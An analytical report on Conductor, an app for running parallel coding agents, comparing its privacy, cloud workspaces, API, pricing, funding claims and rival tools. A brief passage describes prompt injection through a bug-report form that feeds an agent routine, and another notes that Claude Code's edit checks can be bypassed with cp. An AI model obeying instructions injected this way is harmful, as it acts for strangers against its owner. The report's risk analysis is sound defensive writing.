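Some optional features also send part of a chat to another company. According to Conductor's June 2026 privacy notice, the app may send the first message to an outside AI provider to generate a title. If the developer began the search chat by pasting in a confidential customer complaint, it could go to a company other than the one running the agent. The notice also says that Conductor doesn't store the message or use customers' data to train models.

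Until a release on 15 October 2026 fixed the error, error reports could include message text or a workspace's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. This could happen only when automatic branch naming failed, but it means the assurance that the company doesn't access local chats had at least one exception.

A setting called "Enterprise data privacy" turns off features that need outside AI providers, including automatic chat titles. It also disables custom MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools. Judging by the privacy page, a team can turn the setting on for everyone through `.conductor/settings.toml`. But local workspaces ignore setup scripts saved in that file and may ignore this setting too, so it's safer for each developer to turn it on in the app and check that it has taken effect.

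### A separate machine for each agent

On 30 July 2026, Conductor (2026) released a hosted version called Conductor Cloud as part of version 0.78.0. In an interview with the software company Mastra, *Multiplayer Coding Agents in the Cloud*, Holtz said the reason was that keeping agents on a laptop no longer made sense once models like Anthropic's Claude Fable could run for hours or days.

Each cloud workspace runs in its own microVM, a small, fast-starting virtual machine that isolates it from other workloads on the same server. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, provides the microVMs. Each runs Linux and has eight virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 32 GB of temporary storage.

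A new machine would have the same missing-files problem as a new worktree, so Conductor starts every cloud workspace from a shared template called the Cloud Computer. An administrator chooses up to 50 GitHub repositories, enters passwords and other settings, and writes a script to install software. Conductor's *Cloud Computer* explains that the app clones the repositories and runs the script once to produce a "build". New workspaces start from the latest successful build, while existing ones stay as they are.

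For the recipe site, the install script might add a browser for automatic tests. A separate setup script would still run `npm install` in each new workspace, in case the package list has changed since the last build. At the July launch, Conductor's "Files to copy" feature skipped binary files in cloud workspaces, so it would not have copied the test database, `recipes.sqlite`. The setup script could create a fresh database instead.

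An agent can do most of this preparation. At the end of setup, Conductor opens an Admin workspace with a ready-made prompt to check that the tests and applications run in every repository. The agent may edit the scripts and run builds without asking at each step, but it can't change the saved passwords or add repositories. Workspaces receive those passwords as environment variables, so Conductor warns administrators not to ask an agent to print them in a chat or log.

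Once the workspaces are running, they avoid some of the local version's problems. All three copies of the recipe site can use port 3000, because each is on a different machine. To look at one, the developer forwards its port to the Mac, where it might appear as `localhost:52143`. Each copy also has its own database, unless the developer connects them to an outside one.

Conductor can mirror a cloud workspace in a local folder on the Mac, but it syncs changes only from the cloud to the Mac. If the developer fixes a typo in the local copy, the fix doesn't reach the agent, and the next sync may overwrite it. Conductor's *Work with cloud workspaces* recommends making changes by connecting an editor over SSH, a standard way of working on another computer through an encrypted connection.

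### Shared chats, the API and the iPhone app

Cloud workspaces belong to an organization, and its members can open each other's workspaces and chats. If the developer of the recipe site goes on holiday halfway through the search task, a colleague can read the conversation, send the agent another message or take over the workspace. Conductor calls this multiplayer. Since October, agents have been able to tell which person sent each message, which helps when two people give conflicting instructions.

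The sharing also lets the rest of the organization see a developer's abandoned ideas and clumsy prompts. Teammates can view a chart of how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) a person uses each day. Some teams will find this useful for learning from each other, and others may see it as surveillance.

The Conductor API lets programs control cloud workspaces. A script could assign the search task like this:

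1. It creates a workspace for the recipe repository and names the agent and model it wants.
2. It sends the prompt and asks for a pull request.
3. It checks the chat's status every minute or two and sends further instructions if the agent gets stuck.
4. When the agent has finished, it reads the reply and passes the link to the developer.

In the third step, a script that checks too early could report a finished task before any work has begun, because Conductor's cloud service shows the status as "idle" both before the agent starts and after it finishes. The script therefore needs to wait for "working" first, as Conductor recommends in its API documentation. The documentation still describes the API as a beta that may change.

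Agents can use the API too. In organizations with the current version of Cloud, new workspaces receive an access token by default, so an agent can split up a large task and start more agents on the parts. Users can turn this off for new workspaces. Local agents don't have this ability, and only the user can create a local workspace.

The API also supports routines, which are saved prompts that run in a new workspace whenever something triggers them. The recipe site could have a form for reporting faults and send each report to a routine that investigates it and opens a pull request. The trigger is a secret web address. Conductor makes no other check, so anyone who has the address can start the routine, which runs with its owner's Git and agent credentials. Revoking the owner's API key doesn't disable the address, so the owner has to replace the address separately.

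Even if the address stays secret, a visitor could type instructions for the agent into the form instead of describing a fault, because the text of the report becomes part of the agent's prompt. It would be sensible to give such a routine few passwords and have a person review every pull request before merging it.

Conductor released its iPhone app on 2 October 2026, two months after Cloud. At first the app worked only with cloud workspaces, where developers could chat with agents and merge pull requests. Later that month, an experimental feature called remote control extended it to local workspaces. After scanning a code to pair the phone with the Mac, the developer can start tasks, send messages and stop agents remotely. The agents still run on the Mac, which has to stay awake. Conductor keeps it awake while the phone is connected and the Mac is plugged in.

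### Local or cloud

| | Local workspace | Cloud workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Separate folder and branch, with the user's rights on the Mac | Separate microVM, with no access to the Mac by default |
| Company's access | No routine access to code or chats | Stores chats and has technical access to code and logs |
| Running time | While the Mac is on and Conductor is open | Continues with the Mac off, but stops after 23 hours 50 minutes at most |
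| Repositories | GitHub and other Git hosts | GitHub only |
| Price | Free | From $50 a month |

The cloud version is safer for the developer's computer, because an agent there can delete every file on its own machine without touching the developer's documents or the other two workspaces. But the agent still needs access to the code, and often to passwords and a GitHub account, so a hostile package could steal the photo-service password from a microVM much as it could from a Mac.

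Developers can let a cloud agent run commands on their Mac through a tool called `RunLocalCommand`. This might be useful for an iPhone app, which needs Apple's Mac-only development tools. It also brings back the risk that isolating the agent on a separate machine was supposed to remove, so it makes sense to allow it only for tasks that need it.

The company gets more access in return. Conductor has to store cloud chats on its own servers so that agents can keep working and teammates can follow along. According to its *Pricing* page, Conductor has a SOC 2 Type II attestation, an outside auditor's report on how its security controls worked over a period of time. Even so, a team that can't let another company hold its code would need local workspaces. When Conductor published its *Cloud FAQ*, it planned a version that customers could host themselves but hadn't released it.

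Cloud workspaces don't quite allow the days of uninterrupted work that Holtz had in mind. They go to sleep after 20 minutes without activity, which shouldn't affect a busy agent, but they also sleep after 23 hours and 50 minutes, even in the middle of a task. Files and chats survive sleep, but running programs don't, so the developer may have to restart a server or resend an interrupted message. An overnight task fits within the limit, but a weekend-long task needs a person or script to check on it.

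Conductor's pricing page lists Pro at $50 a month, including Cloud, the API, the iPhone app and shared workspaces for up to five Pro users. Teams costs $60 per user a month and adds central billing and admin controls. A group of five would pay $250 a month on Pro or $300 on Teams, plus whatever they pay for the agents. Both plans include computing time, though Conductor planned to charge for it separately. Enterprise customers negotiate their own price.

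These prices date from before the sale to Meta, so anyone considering a subscription should check the current terms. When Conductor announced in November that it would close Cloud, a decision it later reversed, it let existing Pro users keep the paid features for free. Local workspaces are free either way, so a developer who can leave a Mac running may need Cloud only for its isolation or for working with other people.

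## The case for a separate app, and the $22 million raised on it

Holtz and de Campos made their fullest case for Conductor on the company's hiring page. They wrote that coding agents already do what junior engineers used to do and will soon do senior engineers' work, so "humans are becoming full-time AI-managers." They think these managers will need software, and that the AI orchestrator has the best chance of becoming the main interface for them. If Conductor wins this category, they wrote, the company will be "massive".

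### Engineers as managers

An editor is the right tool for a developer who writes the recipe site's search box by hand and spends most of the afternoon in `recipes.js`. With three agents, the developer spends the afternoon describing tasks, answering questions, trying out pages and reading diffs. An editor opens on a file, but this developer mostly wants to know which agent is waiting, which has finished and what each one changed.

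The founders don't expect one app to replace all the others. They say AI-managers use Conductor alongside coding software such as Cursor and the terminal app Warp, and alongside tools that human managers already used, such as Linear and the messaging app Slack. They admit that the orchestrator is the newest and least established of these, but they back it because, they say, it's the only one designed for AI from the start. This is a little unfair to Cursor, whose makers have always sold it as an AI editor. But Cursor, like Melty, began as a modified copy of VS Code, which Microsoft designed for a person typing code.

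The best argument for an independent company may be that its app can work with every maker's agent. Conductor leaves this off its hiring page, but on its home page it invites developers to bring their own subscriptions and keys for several agents. In *Orchestras, not Factories*, a conference talk on 30 June, Holtz (2026) described the app as one interface that replaces a bunch of terminal windows for Claude Code, Codex or any other agent. He also urged engineers to try new tools almost as soon as they come out.

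A developer who follows that advice may change agents several times a year. In Conductor, they could give the next search task to Codex instead of Claude Code and still review and merge the same way. Anthropic has little reason to make that switch easy. Still, Conductor began with Claude Code alone, so the founders seem to have added this argument later.

Their own experience complicates the idea of a full-time manager. Holtz told Mastra that he hadn't wanted a terminal in the app because he thought it belonged to the past, but it's still there and still useful. The team also gave in to users who wanted to edit code by hand, and called the feature "caveman mode". In his June talk, Holtz said the company keeps "slop-free zones", parts of the code where a person has to review changes strictly. One is the migrations file, which contains instructions for changing the database's structure. He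 said the team had to rewrite the whole app a couple of times because they hadn't been careful enough about these zones. The team still reads some code, though less with each new generation of models.

### How many agents one person can manage

Nabeel Hyatt and his fellow investor Kelton discussed Conductor on their podcast, *Hallway Chat*, on 26 March 2026, four days before the company announced an investment from their venture capital firm, Spark. Hyatt described using Conductor and Claude as "plate spinning". About every three minutes, an agent came back to him, and he looked at the result, asked for a change and switched to another agent. He said he was working on five branches across six projects, and took a nap afterwards.

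Rough arithmetic shows why this is tiring and why better models might help. A person can keep about four agents busy if each works for three minutes and then needs one minute of attention, or about thirteen if each works for two hours and then needs ten minutes. These estimates ignore the effort of remembering what each agent was doing, which probably grows with the number of agents, and the second assumes that ten minutes is enough to check two hours of work.

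In March, Hyatt thought long-running agents were still largely speculative and about a year away. But by the summer, long-running models had led Conductor to build Cloud, and Holtz told Mastra that the models needed much less prodding. He recalled that running even three to five Claude Codes at once had seemed "crazy" when Conductor launched.

People also got stuck at roughly three to five agents. According to *Solving Real Friction*, a written summary of a Y Combinator video with both founders, Holtz said that getting past that number would need "a higher level abstraction", meaning some way to manage agents without following each one. Conductor's shared workspaces and API may be steps towards this, but the team was still working out how to use them. Holtz told Mastra that his colleagues mostly used sharing to quickly review each other's changes and hadn't decided whether to work on a prompt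 together or prepare plans separately first.

He also seems to have had two futures in mind. In the June talk, he objected to the popular term "software factory". He wanted to feel like someone in front of an orchestra of people and agents, able to zoom in on the details, rather than a line manager pushing buttons. But he later told Mastra that agents might become Conductor's main users, creating workspaces and deciding when to merge.

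On its Y Combinator profile, the company describes its product as "the human interface to AI organizations." If agents take over most of the managing, that interface becomes less valuable, because agents can work through an API and don't need a graphical interface. The founders' case is strongest while agents are good enough to run in large numbers but still need a person's judgement, and nobody knows how long that will last.

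Holtz also warned engineers against spending too much time on elaborate ways of working, such as "Ralph loops", in which a developer runs an agent on the same prompt repeatedly until it finishes the job. If the technique works for everyone, he said, it's better to wait for Anthropic or OpenAI to build it into the standard harness. This advice is awkward for his own company, because a developer could reason the same way about running agents in parallel.

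The investors had thought about this too. Hyatt said on *Hallway Chat* that Cursor had already copied Conductor, but he expected people who had invented one good thing to invent others. He also asked Fraser Kelton whether the same companies would supply both tools for managing several agents at once and long-running agents. Kelton first said yes, then maybe not, and decided that it depended on how much the models would end up doing by themselves.

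### The Series A and the seed round

On 30 March 2026, Conductor (2026) announced a Series A of $22 million from Spark and another venture capital firm, Matrix. A Series A is usually a start-up's first large investment round, after a smaller seed round that pays for early development. Ilya Sukhar of Matrix, who had led Conductor's seed round, was joining its board. Hyatt represented Spark. Y Combinator also took part, as did founders of Linear and of Notion, which makes software for notes and documents.

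Holtz and de Campos wrote that they built the first version to run small AI teams on their MacBooks, but that Conductor would become "the platform for managing huge AI organizations". They wanted it available everywhere from a phone to a customer's virtual private cloud, a closed-off section of a cloud provider's servers. Conductor Cloud and the iPhone app were the first parts of this plan to appear.

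The announcement is celebratory, and some of it is hard to take literally. The founders wrote, without giving an example, that Claude was getting through ten-week roadmaps in an hour, which would be a 400-fold speed-up for one engineer working 40 hours a week.

The hiring page lists $24 million. The two figures could both be right if $22 million is the Series A alone and $24 million is everything the company had raised. The other $2 million or so would then be the seed round and any other early money, such as Y Combinator's original investment. Conductor hasn't published a breakdown.

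Some funding databases are less reliable. VCBacked dates the Series A to May 2026 and lists $22 million as the total for all rounds. It also describes Conductor as an open-source code editor, which suggests its entry mixes up Conductor and Melty.

The investment shows that experienced people thought the founders might be right, but a venture capital firm doesn't need most of its investments to succeed. In a February overview of its funds, Spark Capital (2026) describes its early-stage strategy as "high risk, high reward". An early-stage fund makes 20 to 25 Series A investments and aims to own 15–20% of each company. Spark also owns part of Anthropic, so it can profit whether developers run Claude Code through Conductor or directly.

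Hyatt's own predictions don't all favour Conductor's business. He said the best size for a software team had been about six to eight people for 50 years and was now two, with the second person there mainly to discuss ideas. Conductor charges for each user, so a customer whose teams shrank that much would need fewer subscriptions unless it also created more teams. Holtz expects better models to make companies more ambitious, so that they need more people as well as more agents. That would be much better for Conductor, but both men were giving only their impressions.

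### What the growth figures count

Conductor published three main figures about its popularity. All come from the company itself, and none has a definition attached.

The first, "enormous user growth (10x since January)", appeared in the Series A announcement. Growing tenfold in about three months means doubling roughly every four weeks. But the founders didn't give a starting number, so users could have grown from 500 to 5,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000. They also didn't explain whether a user was someone who worked in the app every day or someone who had opened it once. The hiring page still had "grown 10x since January" after Cloud launched at the end of July, probably because nobody had updated the sentence, though growth may have slowed sharply.

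Coding agents were also spreading fast. On the podcast, Kelton said that engineers' work had changed dramatically since December, when a new model, Opus 4.5, made Claude Code much more capable. He had seen figures showing that use of one open-source package had shot up since mid-December, apparently because Claude Code kept choosing it. Conductor would probably have grown in those months even if only a small, steady share of Claude Code's users wanted a separate app.

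The founders also wrote in March that "dozens of engineers" were using Conductor at each of twelve companies: Google, Meta (which later bought Conductor), HubSpot, Chime, Intercom, Ramp, Datadog, Block, Flexport, Rippling, Amazon and Spotify. If "dozens" means between 24 and 99, the total is between about 300 and 1,200 engineers. That's respectable for an app less than a year old, but tiny next to the number of engineers at Google and Amazon. It also doesn't mean that any of these companies had bought or approved the app, since engineers could download it for free. The founders added that Y Combinator start-ups were writing all their code in Conductor, but didn't say how many start-ups.

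By November, Conductor's home page had a larger number, "Trusted by 100k+ builders". This could count everyone who had ever created an account or downloaded the app, or only those who used it each month. The first kind of total can keep rising even if most people stop using the app.

The page lists eight companies below that claim, and six of them have another connection to Conductor. Founders of Linear and Notion invested in Conductor, as did Y Combinator. Ramp is in Spark's portfolio. Vercel supplies the machines for Conductor Cloud, and PostHog stores the app's usage data. Only Square and Spotify have no obvious tie. The list is therefore weaker evidence of demand from unconnected companies than it looks, though engineers at the other six may well like the app, and start-ups often find their first customers through investors and suppliers.

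These figures don't include the number of paying customers. The company sold an enterprise version by March, but the ordinary local app was free. When Conductor announced its sale in November, it promised refunds to "active subscribers", so it had some paying customers. If 2% of 100,000 people had paid $50 a month, the company would have earned $1.2 million a year, but the 2% is only an illustration. Conductor didn't publish its revenue, its number of active users or the share of new users still using the app after a month. The last of these would have been the most useful for judging the founders' argument, because people try many free AI tools and keep few of them.

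### What changed for the people using it

Conductor's favourite testimonial comes from an unnamed engineer at Ambrook, an accounting-software company. "A huge amount of my work now is wildly parallelized," the engineer told Holtz on a call, adding that it had been a while since a developer tool had changed their life. Conductor quotes the engineer in its Series A announcement and on its hiring page, and Y Combinator's *Product Engineer*, an advertisement for a job at Conductor, repeats the quotation. Readers who see all three might think that several customers had praised the app.

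On Conductor's home page, Frank, a product designer at the AI company Thinking Machines, compares using the app to "going from typing with two fingers to having eight arms". He describes how the app feels, but doesn't mention what he built with it or how it affected the quality of his work.

Hyatt's account has more detail, though he had also invested in the company. He built Camp, an app in which a group of people can work with an AI together, in what he called "a couple of hard weeks". Kelton said they had estimated that this would have taken a team of ten people seven or eight months before Claude. Hyatt said he didn't do it with a single prompt. He went back and forth with the AI many times, and he started from the code of Chorus, the Conductor founders' earlier chat app, because he trusted their taste. Much of the saving must therefore have come from Claude and Chorus, and his account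 doesn't show how much came from running several agents at once.

The change came for the founders when Holtz first gave an agent a task, pressed Command-N and gave a second agent another. According to *Solving Real Friction*, he then saw a small unread dot, which meant an agent had finished. The dot is a modest improvement on checking terminal windows, but it directly addresses early users' complaints about paused and forgotten agents.

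Karla Burnett of Lorikeet said on the StaffEng Podcast that engineers at her small company have a Slack channel for discussing how they work. They all use agents, but they debate how to run them: "Would you rather use conductor or superset or just use it natively?" Superset is a rival orchestrator, and "natively" means using Claude Code or Codex without one. Her colleagues had accepted much of the founders' argument about how engineers' work was changing, but they hadn't agreed that this required a separate app.

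## The case for the agent makers' own tools and for open-source alternatives

The argument for the "native" option that Burnett's colleagues debate is that Anthropic and OpenAI already supply the agents, so they may as well supply the screen for running several of them. Other developers want a separate app, but one that is open source and can run on any computer, with any agent. By autumn 2026, both groups could have run the recipe site's three tasks without Conductor.

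### Three tasks in Claude Code alone

Claude Code can create its own worktrees. The developer opens three terminal windows and types one of these commands in each:

```sh
claude --worktree dark-mode
claude --worktree search-box
claude --worktree sort-by-time
```

According to Anthropic's page on worktrees, the second command creates the folder `.claude/worktrees/search-box` inside the project, with a branch called `worktree-search-box`. The branch starts from GitHub's version of `main`. Claude Code downloads that version only if the last download was more than 24 hours ago, so the starting point may be up to a day out of date.

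Claude Code reads the same `.worktreeinclude` file as Conductor, so the recipe site's two-line list works in both. Without that file, Claude Code doesn't even copy `.env`. The developer still has to install the outside code or ask Claude to do it.

Claude Code gives the original folder some protection. If the search agent tries to edit `header.html` there instead of in its own copy, Claude Code blocks the edit and names the worktree the agent should use. It also blocks Git commands aimed at the original folder. But it doesn't track which files a command writes, so the agent could still overwrite the page with `cp`, the command for copying files. These checks will catch many accidents, but they aren't a security barrier.

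With three terminal windows open, a developer can again forget about an agent. Anthropic addresses this with agent view, one screen that lists all of a developer's background sessions. The developer opens it with `claude agents` and adds a session by typing a task and pressing Enter. Sessions that need an answer or have a pull request to review go to the top. A small model summarizes each session in one line, and the developer can answer most questions without opening the full conversation. Agent view is close to the dashboard that the tmux user on Hacker News wanted in July 2025, although Anthropic still calls it a research preview.

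Claude can also divide up the work itself. If the developer wanted every recipe page to use metric units, the `/batch` command could split the change among 5 to 30 subagents, each in its own worktree. In agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default, a lead session directs other sessions. The sessions in a team don't get separate worktrees, so each one needs its own set of files to edit.

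Sessions that the developer starts separately can exchange messages, which might prevent the worst problem on the recipe site, a clash that Git would not have reported. When the sorting agent converts cooking times from words to numbers, the developer can ask it to tell the search session. But somebody or one of the agents has to realise that the other session needs to know.

### The Claude desktop app

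Anthropic also has a graphical app that looks a lot like Conductor. According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, each session in a Git project gets its own worktree. Command-N starts another session, the same shortcut Holtz used when he gave a second agent its first task. The developer can comment on lines of the diff, ask Claude to review the changes, and follow the pull request's automatic tests.

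Claude can start the recipe site in a built-in browser, type a word into the search box, take a screenshot and fix any problems it finds. By default, it checks its work like this after every edit. Sessions can run on the developer's computer, in Anthropic's cloud or on another machine over SSH. The app works on macOS and Windows, with a Linux version in beta.

With auto-fix switched on, Claude also repairs failed tests on a pull request, and with auto-merge it merges the pull request once every check passes. Together they could take a small change from prompt to `main` with nobody watching. They could also merge the broken search box, because each branch passed its tests separately. A developer with several related tasks in progress would be wise to leave auto-merge off, or to have GitHub require a person's approval.

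### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI and Conductor's founders both argue that developers need a new kind of app for working with coding agents, but they disagree about who should make it. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* describes the product as "a command center for agents" and argues that this way of working demands a different kind of tool.

For each task, the developer chooses one of three modes, according to OpenAI's *Codex app features*. Local mode works in the project's existing folder, Worktree mode makes a separate copy, and Cloud mode runs the agent on a remote machine. All three recipe-site tasks would need Worktree or Cloud mode, because two Local tasks would edit the same files. The developer can then comment on the diff, undo parts of it and create a pull request. In April, OpenAI added tools for reviewing pull requests and connecting to remote machines, according to *Codex for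 (almost) everything* (2026).

The Codex app also has a sandbox, which limits the folders and network connections the agent can use and by default keeps it to the current project. The search agent should therefore have to ask before deleting the test database from the original folder. In a local Conductor workspace, the same command could run with all the developer's permissions on the Mac.

Cursor now has a separate workspace for agents, the Agents Window. Cursor's *What is multi-agent coding?* says developers can start agents from Slack, GitHub, Linear or a phone, and move a task between their computer and the cloud with a click. The window also supports worktrees. When the search box is ready to test, the developer can bring its branch into the original folder with one click, according to Cursor's *Worktrees in Agents Window*. Conductor's Spotlight does a similar job.

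Cursor's cloud agents each get their own virtual machine, where they can open a browser and test their changes. According to the description of Anthropic's May conference talk *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), these agents produced more than 30% of the pull requests Cursor merged internally. This shows that Cursor's engineers rely on them, but not that running several at once saved time.

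A maker's own tool can also run other companies' models, as Cursor does. The copy of Cursor's documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026) lists pages for GPT, Grok and Kimi models, which come from three different companies. A developer can switch models while staying in Cursor's own harness.

### Features on release day, one vendor, one bill

Anthropic can change Claude Code and its desktop app together. Conductor has to adapt to changes made elsewhere, in four harnesses at once.

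People using an agent maker's own app wait only for that company to deliver new models and features, while Conductor users also have to wait for Conductor. Conductor often added new models quickly, but they didn't always work at first. It added OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and made it the default for Codex, but its release notes show that the model failed for people who had signed in to Codex with ChatGPT until a later update fixed it. Smaller features could take longer. Conductor users couldn't correct a Cursor agent while it was working until 29 September, nearly four months after the app added Cursor.

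Using the agent maker's own tools also means trusting one company fewer. A team that already sends code to Anthropic can use Anthropic's tools without assessing Conductor's privacy policy, its GitHub permissions or the contents of its error reports. This may not matter much to a hobbyist, but a bank might spend more time approving a new supplier than its engineers would save by using the app.

Local Conductor was free, so the argument about bills depends on how the agent maker charges for use through another company's app. In *Anthropic killed Conductor.build's subscription pricing*, the developer simion described getting used to Conductor just before Anthropic moved Agent SDK use to a separate monthly credit. On simion's plan the credit was worth $100, which real work used up in less than a day.

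That is first-hand evidence that the new terms affected Conductor, at least for a time, though it's only one person's account. Using Anthropic's own app avoids the question, but parallel work still isn't cheap, because every session draws on the same subscription allowance.

A developer who stays with Anthropic's tools also gives up some choice. Anthropic says that the workers are all Claude sessions, whichever of its methods a developer uses. To use another company's agent, the developer has to connect it to Claude as an outside tool. Asking Codex for a second opinion on the search code would take some setup, whereas in Conductor the developer can just open another chat.

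### Conductor's reply to the agent makers

According to Conductor's comparison with Claude Code, the two aren't really rivals. Claude Code is the harness, and Conductor is "the workspace layer" around it. The page's advice is to use Claude Code directly for a single task, and Conductor for several tasks that need set-up, testing and review.

This described Claude Code better in 2025 than in 2026. Conductor's *Compare AI coding agents and workspaces*, based on documentation from June, gives Claude Code only a "Partial" for keeping tasks on separate branches and in separate worktrees. Anthropic has since caught up on this point. Its current documentation describes a worktree for every session in the desktop app, as well as checks that keep agents' edits inside that worktree.

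The case for Conductor is stronger when a developer uses agents from more than one maker. Conductor's *Run parallel Codexes with worktrees and a UI* acknowledges that the Codex app has worktrees, but recommends Conductor for people who want Codex to follow the same steps as Claude Code. Suppose the recipe site's owner uses both makers' apps and changes the command that starts the site. Claude's desktop app stores that command in `.claude/launch.json`, and the Codex app keeps its own settings for each project, so the owner has to update both. Conductor uses one set of scripts for all the agents.

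The review screen also works the same way for all of them. By October, a card at the top of Conductor's pull request page showed the branch, reviews, checks and merge status together. Conductor also refused to merge a pull request if the version on GitHub was newer than the copy in the workspace, so the developer wouldn't accidentally merge something a colleague had added to the search box in the meantime.

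These conveniences are more useful to people who change agents often. Someone who uses only Claude Code would get most of them from Anthropic, on more kinds of computer, without involving another company.

### Paseo and running agents anywhere

Paseo is an open-source app for running many makers' agents. Its main part is a daemon, a program that runs in the background, starts the agents and manages their worktrees. The desktop, web and phone apps connect to the daemon, and so does a command-line tool. The recipe site's developer could leave the daemon running on a Linux machine at home, start a task from a Windows laptop and check it from an Android phone. From a terminal, the command might be:

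```sh
paseo run --host devbox:6767 "run the test suite"
```

Here `devbox` is the name of the machine where the agent will work. Paseo's repository is organised as its marketing describes, with separate packages for the daemon, the phone and web app, the desktop app, the command line and the relay, which carries messages between devices.

Paseo's website lists six agents with built-in support, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, and more than 30 others available through a catalogue. Paseo also gives each worktree its own web address, so the developer would open something like `web--search-box--recipes.localhost` instead of having to remember that search is on port 55110.

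The website lists no sandbox for agents, but the daemon can run in Docker or on a virtual machine, which would keep agents away from the developer's own files. The developer has to set this up and maintain it, whereas Conductor Cloud does both for a monthly fee.

Paseo's licence is Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code, even as part of a closed product. An older summary lists a stricter licence, AGPL-3.0, which requires people who distribute a modified version, or offer one to others over a network, to share its source code. The project evidently changed licence. Users of an open-source tool can keep the version they have, but later versions may have different terms.

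Paseo's table comparing itself with Conductor was partly out of date by October. It lists Conductor's phone app as "coming soon", though the iPhone version was already out. It also leaves the Conductor column blank for reviewing diffs, a central part of the app, and for voice, which Conductor offered as an experimental feature.

According to OpenAlternative, a directory of open-source software, one person maintains Paseo and funds the work through sponsorship. The project depends on that person's time, though it had nearly 27,000 GitHub stars, about five times as many as Melty.

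### Termic and a sandbox on the Mac

Termic exists because of the change to Claude's billing. Simion wrote the first version over a weekend and "a long Monday night", and published it under AGPL-3.0. A later copy of the repository contains 656 commits, so finishing the product took much longer. Still, one experienced developer could rebuild the parts of Conductor they used most in about three days.

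According to simion, Conductor connects to Claude Code through an SDK. Termic runs the ordinary command-line program in a terminal inside its window. Termic's README says that Claude use therefore counts towards the normal subscription. Running the ordinary program also means that new Claude Code features work as soon as Anthropic releases them. Termic has built-in settings for six agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, and developers can add anything else that runs in a terminal.

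On a Mac, Termic can put each workspace in a sandbox. The agent can then write only to its worktree and a few other places, such as its settings and downloaded packages. It can connect only to approved websites, and it can't access folders that usually hold SSH keys and cloud passwords.

Of the three dangerous commands in the section on permissions, Termic's sandbox should stop the one that deletes the test database in the original folder, because that folder is outside the search agent's worktree. Nothing in the README indicates that the sandbox prevents an agent from reading the photo-service password in another workspace. Whether it would stop an agent from deleting a branch on GitHub is less clear. GitHub is on the list of approved sites, but the agent would probably lack the login, since the sandbox also blocks the Mac's password store.

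This is more protection than Conductor offered in a local workspace. The trade-off is that Termic turns off the agent's own permission requests inside the sandbox. Termic has no sandbox on Linux, and Windows users have to build the app from source.

The README lists Conductor as "Paid", although local workspaces were free. It also says that AGPL-3.0 prevents an open project from quietly becoming proprietary. This is true of code already published, but a project's copyright holders can release later versions under a different licence, as Paseo's change shows.

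### Superset, Orca and Nimbalyst

Superset, the other app Burnett's colleagues mentioned, publishes its code but isn't open source in the usual sense. Its Elastic License 2.0 lets people read and modify the code but not sell it as a hosted service. Superset runs on macOS, with an experimental Linux version, and supports any agent with a command-line program. The basic app is free, and a $20 monthly plan adds remote access and an iPhone app that connects to the developer's own machines.

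Superset's comparison with Conductor is the fairest of these pages. It credits Conductor with shared cloud chats and recommends trying both apps with the same code, agent, model and tasks. It also sensibly suggests timing set-up and review separately from the agent's work.

At least two others have more permissive licences. Superset's *Orca vs Conductor (2026)* describes Orca as a cross-platform app that supports more than 25 agents and uses the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Nimbalyst, also MIT-licensed, shows each agent's task as a card on a board. Both descriptions come from companies with a commercial interest.

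### Conductor's reply to open source

Conductor's page on Superset recommends the rival app to developers who want to try many agents or modify its code. Conductor says it doesn't try to support every agent that runs in a terminal. It would rather support a few well and handle the whole process, from preparing the project to merging the pull request.

This might work better for a technical reason. Termic looks for clues in the terminal that an agent has finished, such as the window's title and whether text has stopped appearing. If Anthropic redesigned Claude Code's progress display, Termic might have to change too. An app with a direct connection can receive the agent's messages and actions as data, which makes it easier to display a plan for approval or take a checkpoint after each turn. But that connection needs constant upkeep, and it may be why Conductor came under Anthropic's separate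 billing.

Conductor also has an advantage over Termic in handling pull requests. Termic's diff viewer lets developers comment on lines, but its README still lists creating pull requests in the app as a planned feature. Conductor's case is weaker against Paseo, which already handles pull requests from the first commit to the merge, on GitHub and four other kinds of Git host.

Conductor's page also points out that the team behind Next.js, a popular toolkit for building websites, keeps a Conductor settings file in its official project. This is better evidence than a logo on a home page, because anyone can look at the file. But Next.js comes from Vercel, which supplies the machines for Conductor Cloud.

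None of this helps a developer who uses Windows or Linux, because Conductor's desktop app was only for the Mac.

### Conductor and its rivals in October 2026

The table compares Conductor with five of these tools. Some of the rivals' details date from spring and summer, so those apps may have added features by October.

| | Conductor | Claude desktop app | Codex app | Cursor | Paseo | Termic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
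| **Agents** | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor's own, with several makers' models | 6 built in, 30+ more | 6 built in, plus any terminal agent |
| **Isolation** | Worktree; microVM in the cloud | Worktree, with checks on edits | Optional worktree; sandbox | Worktree; virtual machine in the cloud | Worktree; Docker or virtual machine if the user sets it up | Worktree; optional sandbox on Macs |
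| **Where agents run** | Mac or Conductor Cloud | Own computer, SSH or Anthropic's cloud | Own computer, SSH or OpenAI's cloud | Own computer, SSH or Cursor's cloud | Any machine with the daemon | Own computer |
| **Review tools** | Diff comments, checks, todos, pull requests, merging | Diff comments, AI review, test repair, auto-merge | Diff comments, partial undo, pull requests | Cloud agents test changes and open pull requests | Diff comments, checks, pull requests, merging | Diff comments, AI review |
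| **Platforms** | macOS; iPhone companion app | macOS, Windows, Linux (beta) | macOS, Windows | macOS, Windows, Linux | macOS, Windows, Linux, iPhone, Android | macOS, Linux; Windows from source |
| **Licence** | Proprietary | Proprietary | Proprietary | Proprietary | Apache 2.0 | AGPL-3.0 |
| **Price, without agent use** | Free locally; Cloud from $50 a month | Part of a Claude plan | Part of a ChatGPT plan | Part of a Cursor plan | Free | Free |

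Few of the features listed for Conductor were unique to it. All six tools used worktrees, and nearly all had comments on diffs and some way to handle pull requests. Developers who wanted to run agents from several makers on their own machines could use Paseo or Termic for free. Both supported more agents than Conductor did, and Termic also had a sandbox.

Conductor was the only one of the six that both ran rival makers' own harnesses on cloud machines it managed itself and let colleagues share the chats there. Cursor came closest, since it offered several makers' models in its cloud, but only through its own agent. Conductor's cloud version was less than three months old at the start of October, and it was the part people had to pay for.

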